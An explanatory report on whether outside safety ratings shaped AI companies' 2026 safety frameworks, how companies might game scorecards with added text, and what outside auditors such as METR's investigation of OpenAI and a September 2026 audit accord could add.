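Three of the four companies revised their frameworks within five months of SaferAI's December 2025 study. None of them appears to have publicly credited a rating for the changes, so any evidence that ratings influenced them is circumstantial.

| Company | Change in 2026 | Earlier criticism that it matches | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Lower warning levels beneath its main thresholds (April) | SaferAI: most risks had only a single critical level | New legal duties |
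| Meta | More detail on risks and how they could cause harm (April) | None in particular: SaferAI already rated Meta highest for risk modeling | New legal duties |
| Microsoft | Tracking of loss of control and harmful manipulation (February) | SaferAI: the framework covered few of the main risks | New rules in the EU, California and New York, which Microsoft cited |
| Amazon | No apparent revision | | |

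Google DeepMind's warning levels are the change that a rating most plausibly encouraged. But the company may already have been working on them, and it had legal reasons to revise the text anyway. The Future of Life Institute links the industry's round of fuller frameworks to approaching deadlines in the United States and the EU.

Microsoft's change fits SaferAI's criticism just as well, but here the company gave the law as its reason. xAI did the same in a framework it last updated on December 30, 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, stating that the document complied with the law (xAI, 2025). Years of low grades had not produced as clear a response.

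The EU's code of practice probably had less to do with Meta's revision, because Meta refused to sign it in 2025, but California's law still applied to Meta.

Google DeepMind and Meta mostly did not make the easy governance fixes. In the summer of 2026, the index's reviewers read the companies' newer frameworks. They found that Google DeepMind still had no audit mechanism and no clear authority over safety decisions, and that Meta's board had no stated power over releases. Both companies had also weakened their pause commitments, which raters had wanted them to strengthen.

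Comparing graded and ungraded companies doesn't reveal an effect either. The AI Safety Index grades Google DeepMind and Meta, and both revised their frameworks. It doesn't grade Microsoft or Amazon, but Microsoft revised its framework too. SaferAI graded all four, and Amazon left its framework unchanged despite a score of 18 percent. With only four companies, this comparison could miss a modest effect.

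Ratings have a better record of getting companies to disclose information than of changing their safety policies. Some developers published new information in reports they wrote for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. To show that a rating had changed a safety policy, researchers would need to find a change that a rater had asked for, that no law required and that the company made soon afterward. Internal company emails or meeting minutes would be stronger evidence.

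### Improving the document instead of the practice

Even if ratings influence companies, the easiest response to a bad score is often to write more text. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind zero on three decision-making criteria, including the one for a risk committee, and each is worth 1/64 of the total. If the company added enough text to earn 75 percent on all three, its score would rise by 3 × 75/64, or about 3.5 points, from 20 percent to 24. It would move from just behind Meta to clearly ahead.

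Google DeepMind might earn those points by setting up a committee that can stop a dangerous release or by describing meetings that its managers already hold, and SaferAI would have trouble telling which the company had done.

Meta's treatment of whistleblowers shows that a company's conduct can differ greatly from its written policy. The Future of Life Institute found the quality of Meta's policy reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticize the company, and for suppressing dissent in other cases. They also found Google DeepMind's record inconsistent with its policy, citing complaints of retaliation and employees' objections to military contracts.

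The index could detect this because it has separate indicators for the policy and the track record. This makes it harder to game, and other scorecards could do the same by pairing each promise with a question about whether the company kept it. The method works best when lawsuits, journalists or former employees reveal what a company did. For practices that leave no public trace, such as who can copy a model's weights, the rater has to rely on what the company says.

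Written improvements have some value even if a company makes them to raise its score. Employees can cite a clear promise when managers want to ignore it, and under California's law a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. A vague promise offers neither benefit. However, a rater may award points when a promise is published and never check whether the company kept it.

### What outside auditors could add

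An auditor with access to a company's records could check much of what raters must take on trust. Google DeepMind, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented its framework. An auditor could choose several recent models and ask for the test results, what decisions followed and who made them.

Companies hire outsiders to test their models, but outsiders rarely check whether the companies follow their own rules. The institute found almost no genuinely independent review of companies' safety evaluations, and one of its reviewers noted that Google DeepMind had "no formal audit".

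In METR's investigation of OpenAI, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, far more than the raters behind any scorecard have had. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its analysis.

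OpenAI decided which events and dates were in scope. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some drafting decisions, but it stood by its findings.

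A commenter on METR's post on the forum LessWrong thought OpenAI's terms were far too restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. If companies would not agree to that, the commenter suggested, legislators should consider making investigations compulsory after sufficiently serious incidents. METR's approach could begin within weeks, without a new law, but a company with more to hide can decline.

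Regular audits may soon begin at some of the largest developers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon did not.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. They now have until December 31 to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor, both to monitor the safety of their models. Missing the deadline carries no penalty, as Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors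 to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Audits would help raters only if the auditors published enough of their findings for outsiders to use and asked similar questions at each company, so that the answers were comparable. The auditors would also need protection from the companies that pay them. Financial auditors face the same conflict of interest, but they work under professional standards and can lose their licenses, whereas AI safety auditing has no equivalent profession yet.

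If the audits produce usable evidence, raters could check some of Google's and Meta's claims against an auditor's findings. They would still have to rely on Microsoft's and Amazon's own accounts.
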